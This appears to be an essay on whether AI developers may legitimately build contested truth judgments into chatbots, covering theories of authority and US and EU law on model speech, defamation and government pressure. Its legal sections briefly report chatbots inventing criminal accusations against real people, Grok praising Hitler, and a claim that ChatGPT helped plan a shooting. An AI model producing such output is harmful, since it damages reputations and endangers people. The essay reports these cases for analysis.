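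Estlund models legitimate decisions on the jury trial, whose verdict a jailer must respect even if it is wrong. The verdict has this moral force partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials fairly good at finding the truth. A coin flip would treat everyone equally, but nobody would owe its result the same respect. Employees who approve a model's rules in private may know a lot, but nobody is assigned to argue the other side and they don't announce a decision in public.

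The jury example also shows that a fair procedure can do little for a chatbot's users. Estlund argues that such a procedure gives people moral reasons to obey its results, but not especially strong reasons to believe them. A neighbour can respect an acquittal and still think that the defendant did it. But someone who asks a chatbot about the virus is deciding what to believe, not whether to obey. A fair public panel might give a developer the right to have its model deny the laboratory theory, but users would have little reason to believe the denial without evidence that the panel tends to be right.

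### When others can contest the expertise

Fabienne Peter defends a position between Raz's and Darwall's. She argues that people can hold themselves accountable for what they believe as well as for what they do, so expertise can be a basis for legitimate authority. But political decisions are often so complex that others can validly contest any claim to expertise. In those cases, she argues, authority has to rest on people's accountability to one another. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, she adds that legitimacy depends on how decision-makers respond to evidence as well as on respect for what citizens want.

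On this view, a developer could rely on seismologists about the hollow Earth without consulting the public, but it would have to answer to people who disagree about the laboratory theory. If strong new evidence for the theory appeared and the developer ignored it, the denial would lose its legitimacy even if most users liked it. The word "validly" is hard to apply, because the tobacco companies contested expertise too. A developer therefore has to judge how good an objection is and can't just count the objectors.

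### What writers on AI propose

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that to align AI with human values, developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse as fair, and don't have to discover the one true morality first. He considered three ways to find such principles. Developers could look for principles that many outlooks already support, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Or they could combine people's preferences, for instance by voting.

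Gabriel was writing about values, and his procedures work less well for facts. But they can help people choose rules for handling factual disputes. If people did not know whether they were virologists, supporters of the laboratory theory or parents who wanted a quick answer, they would probably want a model to apply the same standard of evidence to everyone, express uncertainty and change its answer when the evidence changes. They would have little reason to let a company's staff decide the question in secret.

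Lazar argues that people who design and deploy these systems have a duty to explain them. In Abiri's summary, they owe the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to determine whether the system governs them legitimately. Abiri doesn't think this requires explaining every output. A developer could publish stable principles, give short reasons in plain language for its most consequential decisions and offer a predictable way to have them reviewed. For the laboratory theory, the developer might need only half a page to explain what evidence it relied on, when it last reviewed the evidence and what would change its answer.

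Abiri also argues that a body such as Meta's Oversight Board can help justify how Meta moderates content, but can't justify Meta having so much power over public debate. Abiri would therefore bring companies' rulebooks under public law and give affected people ways to shape them. This proposal calls for some caution, because the CDC's reversal on vaccines and autism shows that a public institution can have proper authority and still give a misleading answer.

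In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) put more weight on opposition than on consultation. Anthropic once recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Cohen and Suzor warn that in exercises like this, companies still choose the questions and judge which recommendations are feasible, and an apparent consensus can hide the views of people who didn't take part. They argue that effective opposition requires outsiders who can organise, a separation of powers, and independent information. A user who presses a feedback button has none of these, so a patients' group with access to test results and a reviewer who didn't write the rules would have a much better chance of opposing a judgment effectively.

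Cohen and Suzor don't want every decision to be equally open to challenge, and a developer doesn't need to hold a hearing on whether the Earth is hollow. Organised opponents aren't always right or representative. A well-funded industry can organise more easily than scattered patients, so a developer should respond to the evidence in a complaint, not the number of people who sign it.

### Does choosing a chatbot count as consent?

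If consent gives a doctor the right to treat a patient, perhaps users who choose a developer's chatbot give that developer the right to make truth judgments. Nobody forces them to use it, and a person who asks whether the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory invites an answer.

John Locke argued similarly that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Estlund replies that people could then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of letting them decide whether to be under an authority. Likewise, someone who chose ChatGPT to draft emails hasn't agreed to a judgment about the virus that OpenAI never announced. A patient, by contrast, usually knows that a doctor is giving a professional opinion and can ask about the alternatives.

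Consent is more convincing if a developer publishes its rules and a user picks the model because of them. The user also needs alternatives, which are scarcer in a concentrated market. Even then, consent covers only the person who gives it. If a parent knowingly chooses a model that is wrong about vaccines, the child hasn't agreed to the risk, and neither have the classmates who may catch measles.

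### Do newspapers need this kind of permission?

Newspaper editors decide which claims to print as fact. Readers don't elect them, and few people think a newspaper must represent everyone it affects. If a newspaper may call the laboratory theory false without anyone's permission, a developer can ask why its chatbot may not do the same.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a company needs public authorisation merely to express a view. A small developer that openly builds a conservative or socialist chatbot is much like the publisher of a partisan magazine. It has a duty to be honest with the public about what it is selling, but no duty to present its opponents' views.

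The comparison to a newspaper is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Rivals can check a newspaper's articles more easily than a chatbot's private answers. Readers also know that a newspaper has an editor, and often know its politics. Many people probably use a chatbot more like a dictionary, especially when its developer promises objectivity. If the developer then takes a side in an open dispute without saying so, users have a complaint that readers of a partisan newspaper don't.

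Reach alone can't be the difference, since news agencies supply stories to thousands of outlets and many American towns have had only one newspaper. But critics have also held dominant newspapers to a higher standard. In 1947 the Commission on Freedom of the Press, a private group of mostly academics led by Robert Hutchins, argued that the concentration of the American press gave its owners greater responsibilities to the public. It recommended an independent body to report on the press's performance, and mostly opposed new government controls. The commission treated newspapers as morally answerable for choices they had a legal right to make, and one can view AI developers the same way.

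### Six tests

These arguments support six tests for anyone who builds contested truth judgments into a widely used model:

| Test | What passing requires | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | People can find out how the developer decides that a claim is false, and which disputed claims it has listed | Lazar's duty to explain; Estlund on why nobody consents unknowingly |
| Stated reasons | The developer gives evidence that people who disagree can assess by shared standards | Rawls, if his standard extends to companies; Lazar |
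| A way to contest | Outsiders can challenge a judgment, and someone who didn't make it answers them | Mill; Cohen and Suzor |
| Representation of those affected | People with different outlooks help write the rules | Estlund on acceptability; Gabriel on fair procedures |
| Revision on new evidence | The developer reviews its judgments and can change them promptly | Peter; Mill; Raz, because an outdated answer serves nobody |
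| A real alternative for dissenters | People who reject the judgment can hear the other side and use a different model | Mill; Estlund on consent |

No single theory supports all six tests. A follower of Raz might be satisfied with a reliable model whose developer publishes its error rates and keeps it up to date. Rawls would apply his standard to governments but not to private companies. A company that accepts only one of these theories can reasonably reject some of the tests. But a developer that wants acceptance from people who also disagree about the theories has a reason to meet all six.

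The tests can also conflict. If representatives of the public voted on each claim, they might keep a popular answer after the evidence stopped supporting it. It makes more sense for them to help write the rules and check that staff apply them equally to both sides, while people with the relevant knowledge assess the evidence.

A developer can't apply all six tests to every sentence its model writes. The demands should grow with the number of people who rely on the model, the seriousness of the dispute and the harm a mistake could do. A published general rule is enough to justify rejecting the claim that the Earth is hollow, while flatly denying the laboratory theory would require all six tests. A developer whose model describes the dispute has less to justify, because it decides less on its users' behalf, but it should still be able to explain why it considers the question open.

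## Does free speech law protect a developer's choice of what its model calls false?

In the United States, it probably does. The First Amendment restricts only what governments may do about speech, so a company can't violate it by training its model to deny a disputed claim. The company can probably also invoke it if a government orders it to change the model's answers, but that is less certain because judges have begun to ask whether a model's output is anyone's speech. European law gives users of online services some rights against the companies that run them, but few of those rights help someone who objects to a chatbot's answer.

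### Why a private company can't violate the First Amendment

New York City chose a private nonprofit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network, to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. Two producers, DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez, sued the network for violating the First Amendment, claiming it had punished them for a film that criticised it. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4.

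In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019, Justia), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a private body counts as part of the state only in limited circumstances, for instance when it does a job that only governments have traditionally done, such as running elections. Giving people a forum for speech isn't such a job. A government licence, contract or monopoly doesn't make a company part of the state either, nor does heavy regulation. The four dissenters thought the city had in effect hired the network to run a public forum.

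A user therefore can't sue OpenAI under the First Amendment because ChatGPT denies that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. OpenAI's large market share doesn't change this, since under *Halleck* even a government-granted monopoly doesn't make a private company a state actor. The user may still have a good complaint about legitimacy, but not a constitutional claim. The case would be different if officials had coerced OpenAI into the denial.

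### What the Supreme Court decided about social media

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media companies from suppressing conservative opinions, which officials in both states believed was happening. Florida barred the companies from banning candidates for office and from restricting news organisations because of what they published. Texas barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. According to Reason, both laws also required a company to give users an individual explanation when it removed or altered their posts.

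Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, challenged the Florida and Texas laws. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld Texas's. According to the summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the second court reasoned that content moderation is "not speech." The Supreme Court decided both cases together in July 2024, and Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied heavily on two older decisions.

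The first was *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Florida law gave political candidates the right to a free reply in any newspaper that had attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, demanded space after two hostile editorials. His side argued that a few owners controlled the press and hardly anyone could afford to start a rival paper. The justices took this argument seriously but ruled that the government couldn't tell editors what to print. People who think a handful of AI companies have too much power over public debate make much the same argument, so *Tornillo* is an obstacle to any law based on it.

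The second was *Hurley* (1995). The veterans' group that organised Boston's St Patrick's Day parade refused to let a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish-Americans march under its own banner. Massachusetts courts, applying an anti-discrimination law, ordered the organisers to admit the group, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The organisers could refuse to include a message they didn't want, even though they had let in nearly everyone else and had no single message of their own.

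Kagan drew three principles from these and similar cases. First, selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, so a government interferes with expression when it makes a company carry messages the company would prefer to leave out. Second, this is true even if the company leaves out very little. Third, a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance" (Justia, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, 2024). The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, called these principles "devastating" to the state laws. Kagan concluded that Texas was unlikely to be able to enforce its law against feeds such as Facebook's News Feed.

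But the Court didn't strike down either law. The trade groups had challenged each law as a whole, and the lower courts had not considered how it would apply to other services, such as direct messages. All nine justices therefore agreed to send the cases back, as the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains. Only five joined all of Kagan's opinion. Communications Daily (2024) reported that Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dismissed her discussion of feeds as "nonbinding dicta", remarks that lower courts need not follow. The majority had included the discussion to stop the Texas appeals court from repeating its mistakes, so lower courts would be unwise to ignore it.

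### Barrett's doubts about AI

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote was necessary for that majority of five, so the doubts in her separate opinion carry extra weight. She thought the First Amendment clearly protects a company whose staff decide to remove posts that take a certain position on, say, a public health issue, and then build an algorithm to delete them. The algorithm carries out a human decision. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked what would happen if a company's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left it to work out what was hateful, since perhaps no human would then have chosen to exclude any particular view.

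Alito raised a similar doubt, noting that even the people who build such systems may not understand why the systems decide as they do. Kagan's opinion left the question open because she expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards.

### From arranging posts to writing answers

A developer could argue that it deserves more protection than a social network. Facebook arranges posts that its users write, whereas OpenAI built and trained the model that writes ChatGPT's answers and gave it written rules. If arranging other people's words counts as a company's speech, it would be odd if the answers its own software writes did not.

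The reply is that an editor at the *Miami Herald* had read the editorials about Tornillo, but nobody at OpenAI reads an answer before the user does. The model may also write something its developer never intended and would disown, whereas an editor who prints a mistake has still chosen the words.

Barrett's distinction helps here because developers build in contested truth judgments in several ways, some of which involve a clearer human choice than others. If staff put the laboratory theory on a list of designated falsehoods and immunize the model against it, or call it false in the system prompt, the model's denial carries out their decision, much as the algorithm in Barrett's first example does. If staff only tell the model to reject misinformation, they leave it to judge which claims qualify, as in her example of hateful content. If the denial is a by-product of raters' preferences, there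 may be no human choice to protect. The developer could still cite *Hurley* to argue that it has a right to its product's overall character even without a precise message.

The developer's legal claim is therefore strongest when its choice is most deliberate, whether or not it discloses that choice. Executives who secretly listed the laboratory theory as false would have a better First Amendment argument than a company whose model picked up the same denial by accident, even though the secret list is worse by the standards of most theories of legitimacy.

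Some regulations of models could still be valid. Whether a government may require accuracy, neutrality or disclosure depends on the legal rules for each kind of requirement.

### Whose speech is it?

Courts could protect a model's output as the developer's speech, as the user's, or for the sake of the people who read it.

The first view fits a general-purpose chatbot's treatment of disputed facts fairly well, because documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec record choices about what the model should say. It fits less well when the developer disowns the output. xAI, for instance, blamed a software update for Grok's praise of Hitler, so it can't easily claim that the praise was an editorial choice.

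The second view fits a person who uses a model to draft a pamphlet, then reads it and publishes it. The pamphlet is that person's speech, as it would be if they had used a word processor. Someone who only asks where COVID-19 came from isn't expressing an opinion on the answer, so the second view explains little about the denial.

The third view relies on the listener's right to receive information, so it applies whether or not anyone is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The decision protected the addressees, whatever rights the foreign senders had. By analogy, a government that banned chatbots from discussing the laboratory theory would violate users' rights, even if a chatbot's words were nobody's speech.

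This is probably the safest basis for protection, because it avoids hard questions about what a model's output means or who wrote it. But it protects only users' access to what a developer is willing to offer. It gives users no more right than the other two views do to demand a fairer account of the laboratory theory from OpenAI.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered these arguments in 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been talking to one of its chatbots, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, partly because courts had long rejected similar suits against publishers, film studios and video game makers.

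Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", as Courthouse News reported. In her view, the company had to show that its chatbots resembled other protected media in the ways that matter. According to *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, Garcia's lawyers had also cited a 1983 ruling about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged the public to hear him talk. The judges remarked that a cat has no right to free speech.

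The comparison with the cat is relevant only to the argument that the chatbot itself has rights. Character Technologies also relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway allowed this argument in principle, as the Free Speech Center notes, but declined to decide whether those words were speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, found this part of the order weird and noted her qualification that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage".

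Civil libertarians objected more strongly. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that the order broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also called the ruling a mistake. They have a good point about informative answers. A summary of the evidence on a virus is much like an encyclopedia article, which courts would certainly protect, and a developer defending such a summary could make the comparison that Conway found missing. Her concern may be more persuasive for a chatbot that acts as a teenager's romantic companion.

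The order doesn't bind other judges, and an appeals court is unlikely to review it. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The same argument has since arisen in litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI also argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

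### Does it matter if the model is wrong?

If a model's output is protected speech, it usually stays protected even when it is false. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, the highest American military award, though he had never served. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made such lies a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

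Four of the six justices held that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. They thought the government could answer lies like his by publishing a list of real medal holders. The other two would have allowed more regulation of easily checked falsehoods, but they warned against laws that punish false claims about subjects such as history and social science. The three dissenters agreed. Although the justices disagreed about punishing a plain lie, all nine saw a danger in letting the state punish supposed errors on disputed matters.

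*Alvarez* would therefore make it hard for Congress to punish a developer whose model denies the laboratory theory or one whose model asserts it. The decision still allows laws against falsehoods that cause particular kinds of harm, such as fraud, perjury and defamation (a false statement that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company).

Most contested claims can't be defamatory because they aren't about a particular person or organization, but some are. After the 2020 election, Fox News broadcast claims that Dominion Voting Systems had rigged its machines, and in 2023 it paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit. A developer whose model repeated those claims could face a similar suit, so it has a financial reason to train the model to reject them, in addition to wanting the model to be accurate.

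### Suits over what chatbots say about people

In the best-known American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several unsuccessful attempts, ChatGPT falsely accused Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*).

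The Georgia judge relied on several facts: OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, Riehl didn't believe the accusation, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had also suggested that its model's outputs can't be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". That argument would apply to every output, but a reader who sees a sentence accusing a man of embezzlement takes it as a claim about the man, however the software chose the words.

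On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge denied Google's request to dismiss a similar case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. At this stage, a plaintiff in Delaware has to show only that success is possible. The judge didn't rule on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed that it can for the purposes of its request.

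Starbuck's suit differs from Walters's mainly because Starbuck had complained before the 22 statements appeared. He had sent two letters to Google's legal department and had raised earlier falsehoods publicly in 2023 and 2024. The complaints matter because both sides agreed to treat him as a public figure for now. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Adams noted that Starbuck must eventually prove this about the individuals responsible at Google, not just about the company. That will be difficult if no one there ever saw the statements.

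Starbuck also relies on Gemini's output about itself. He alleges that this output stated that Gemini had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people and that Google had deliberately built it to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. Adams called the theory of deliberate design "sensational" but wouldn't reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, examines this unusual attempt to prove a company's malice with its own chatbot's output. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had earlier called the supposed admissions red herrings, while accepting that some of Starbuck's other allegations could support a claim. It is probably right about the admissions, because a model that generates a false criminal record can just as easily generate a false confession.

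In a third case, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the company is seeking more than $100 million and that a federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026.

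These suits could influence how developers handle disputed claims about people. Once a person has complained, a cautious developer will stop its model from repeating the accusation, whether or not anyone has established that it is false. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it had to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after it falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking an invented conviction harms nobody, but the same caution could help a politician suppress a credible accusation. A suit can also give the plaintiff influence over more than claims about themselves. Starbuck settled an earlier case against Meta in August 2025 and then advised the company on political bias in its AI, a role that no public body had given him.

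### The European Union's Digital Services Act

In the European Union, a user can directly challenge some of a company's decisions about speech. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a social network that removes a post must normally tell the user why and consider a complaint. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision isn't binding.

The DSA now covers at least part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot to come under the stricter rules (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature alone had 159.1 million. OpenAI has until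 January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

| DSA duty | Who owes it | Use to someone who disputes a model's denial |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for a restriction | Services that store users' content | Probably none, because the denial restricts nothing the user posted |
| Hear complaints and accept outside dispute bodies | Online platforms, such as social networks | Probably none, for the same reason |
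| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines | Indirect, if the assessment covers disputed claims |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | Very large platforms and search engines | Indirect |
| Give approved researchers data | Very large platforms and search engines | Indirect, but could reveal how the model treats a claim |

The rules on reasons and appeals are written for cases in which a company has acted against something a user supplied. They may help someone whose account OpenAI suspends, but a person who reads that the laboratory theory is false has lost no post and no account. The DSA's duty to assess risks probably comes closest to helping that person. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists effects on elections, public security and fundamental rights among the risks the newly designated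 services must consider. Freedom of expression is one of those rights, so OpenAI would have reason to examine both the falsehoods ChatGPT spreads and the legitimate views it wrongly rejects.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from what the model learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a system related to the search engine, which would bring it into the risk assessment, but the Commission has yet to settle whether it does. If it doesn't, the same question about the virus could fall inside or outside the assessment depending on whether ChatGPT searched the web. Users would find that distinction hard to follow, especially since a judgment built into the model's weights can affect its answers with or without a search.

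Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI will write the risk assessment itself and choose its own auditors. Access for researchers may therefore be more useful. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. From January, researchers could make similar requests about how ChatGPT selects its sources and try asking for any list of claims that OpenAI has trained it to reject.

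## When does government pressure on AI companies become unlawful coercion?

An American official can legally say that a chatbot's answer is wrong, publish a rebuttal and ask the developer to change it, but violates the First Amendment by threatening to punish the developer unless it suppresses lawful speech. Many cases are hard to classify because officials who pressure companies rarely make explicit threats. Informal government pressure on a private company to change the speech it carries or produces is called *jawboning*, and some of it is legal.

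### Persuasion and threats

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from publications it found objectionable. The commission couldn't ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent a distributor lists of titles, along with reminders that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the local police had the lists too. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued.

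The commission replied that it had only given advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court sided with the publishers, finding that the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and so had not complied voluntarily.

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York. She met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London in February 2018, 13 days after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that she offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed.

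In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Maria Vullo, a former New York financial regulator, violated the First Amendment if she pressured insurers to cut ties with the NRA as the group alleged. Some of the NRA's insurance did break New York law, and Vullo was free to act against it and to criticise the group as harshly as she liked. But she couldn't use her regulatory powers to punish the NRA for promoting guns. The justices added that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, since a company that turns it down can expect the penalty.

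Lower courts usually weigh four things to tell coercion from persuasion: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. None is decisive. To illustrate the role of power, the Supreme Court gave the example of a local group in New York, which would worry more about a stern letter from Manhattan's chief federal prosecutor than about one from a school board in another state.

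Winning on this point doesn't guarantee compensation. In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

### Murthy v. Missouri

In May 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials, accusing them of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful posts. Five people later joined the suit: three doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates, the owner of a news website, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana campaigner against mask and vaccine mandates. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes what the officials did and what the appeals court concluded:

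| Officials | Contacts with the companies | Appeals court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Pressed Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, to suppress vaccine misinformation | Coercion and significant encouragement |
| Surgeon General | Publicly urged companies to penalise repeat offenders | The same, acting with the White House |
| CDC | Flagged trends and sample posts, and checked claims when companies asked | Significant encouragement only |
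| FBI | Warned of false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and a possible Russian leak of hacked material | Coercion and significant encouragement |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation, typically saying it would not retaliate | Significant encouragement only |

By *significant encouragement*, the appeals court meant that officials had taken an active part in a company's decisions, with or without a threat.

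Some White House messages were aggressive. Rob Flaherty, the White House's director of digital strategy, was annoyed that Facebook had left up a video questioning a vaccine, and wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". A colleague told Facebook that the White House was considering its options. Officials publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which shields online companies from liability for what their users post.

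Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, ordered federal agencies in July 2023 to stop urging social media companies to remove protected speech. The appeals court narrowed the order so that it barred only coercion and significant encouragement. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision 6–3.

Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that none of the plaintiffs had *standing*, the right to bring the case in a federal court, so the majority didn't decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that an official would soon cause a company to restrict one of them.

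Barrett wanted evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular company about a topic before that company restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it. The companies had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the contacts at issue, had their own reasons for doing so, and sometimes told the White House that a post didn't break their rules. Hines came closest to providing that evidence, but Facebook had started limiting her pages in October 2020, before President Biden took office, and the White House's pressure had mostly stopped by the time she sued in August 2022. An order against the officials wouldn't have made Facebook drop a policy, even one it had adopted under pressure.

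The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear what other people would have posted. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad", because it would let any user sue over the censorship of anyone else. She wrote that a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker. Professors have one, for example, when they invite a foreign scholar and the government then denies the scholar a visa.

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, thought that Hines had shown enough to sue and that the White House had plainly broken the law. He argued that a president can't put a newspaper out of business, but that internet companies are more vulnerable to government pressure because they depend on Section 230, fear antitrust suits and need American diplomats' help with foreign regulators. He warned that officials would learn from the decision that subtle coercion may succeed.

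The two opinions also differ on why Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made. Barrett noted that Facebook announced its stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Alito cited a later report by the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, in which a Facebook executive said the company had removed posts about the laboratory theory because it was under pressure "from the administration and others". A company can act on pressure it expects, so the dates don't settle the question. Even with Facebook's internal messages, people still disagree about who was responsible for the ban.

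### What the settlement binds

The case returned to the lower courts, and the Trump administration settled it in March 2026. Judge Doughty approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. For ten years, the Surgeon General's office, the CDC and CISA may not threaten companies to make them suppress protected speech, or direct their moderation decisions, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. The agencies may still tell a company that a post is wrong if they attach no threat, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

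The decree protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official accounts of Missouri and Louisiana, and only on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It doesn't cover chatbots, and it doesn't bind the White House or the FBI, although the appeals court had found that both probably coerced companies.

The *Missouri v. Biden* settlement did not establish that the government censored Americans, although Senator Eric Schmitt's office presents it that way in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026). The government admitted no wrongdoing, according to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*, and no court made a final ruling on the constitutional question. The complaint also concerned the conduct of the administration's political opponents, so the administration had little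 reason to defend that conduct. It later settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit* (2026).

### Two demands about chatbots

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta to complain that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. According to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, Bailey called ChatGPT's answer objectively wrong and threatened to investigate OpenAI. He cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. He did not sue OpenAI. Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal officials had coerced companies into policing speech.

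A state can punish a business for lying about its product, so Bailey would have had a good case if a company had promised neutral answers and secretly trained its model to rank one politician lower. But he inferred deception from the answer itself, and a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh Trump's policies on Israel against, for example, his 2022 dinner with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, whom Trump said he didn't know.

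At a Senate hearing on jawboning in October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her and about Robby Starbuck, the activist who is suing Google in Delaware. When a Google executive explained that language models sometimes generate false information, Blackburn replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Mchangama reports in *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots* that Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. Developers could still use the model, and copies already downloaded still worked.

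Blackburn had good reason to be angry. A person can lose a job or an election over an invented accusation of a crime, and a senator has as much right to complain as any other victim. Google may also have agreed with her, since it said it had never intended consumers to use Gemma for factual questions.

| What courts consider | Vullo and Lloyd's (as alleged) | Bailey and OpenAI | Blackburn and Google |
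|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | An offer in a private meeting | A formal letter alleging deception | A blunt public demand |
| Power over the company | Could investigate and fine it | Could investigate and sue it | One vote in the Senate and a seat on a committee that oversees the industry |
| Company's reaction | Agreed to cut ties with the NRA | No reported change | Withdrew consumer access |
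| Bad consequences mentioned | Penalties for unrelated violations | An investigation | None in the reported exchange |
| Speech at stake | Lawful advocacy | An opinion about a president | False claims about individuals, but also everything else the model could write |

Bailey's letter is much closer to coercion. He had the power to carry out his threat, and the threat was aimed at an opinion. In May 2025 a federal appeals court had upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from enforcing a demand for documents against Media Matters, a liberal group, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. OpenAI could have made a similar argument without having to show that it gave in, since the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Vullo* that officials may not even attempt such coercion.

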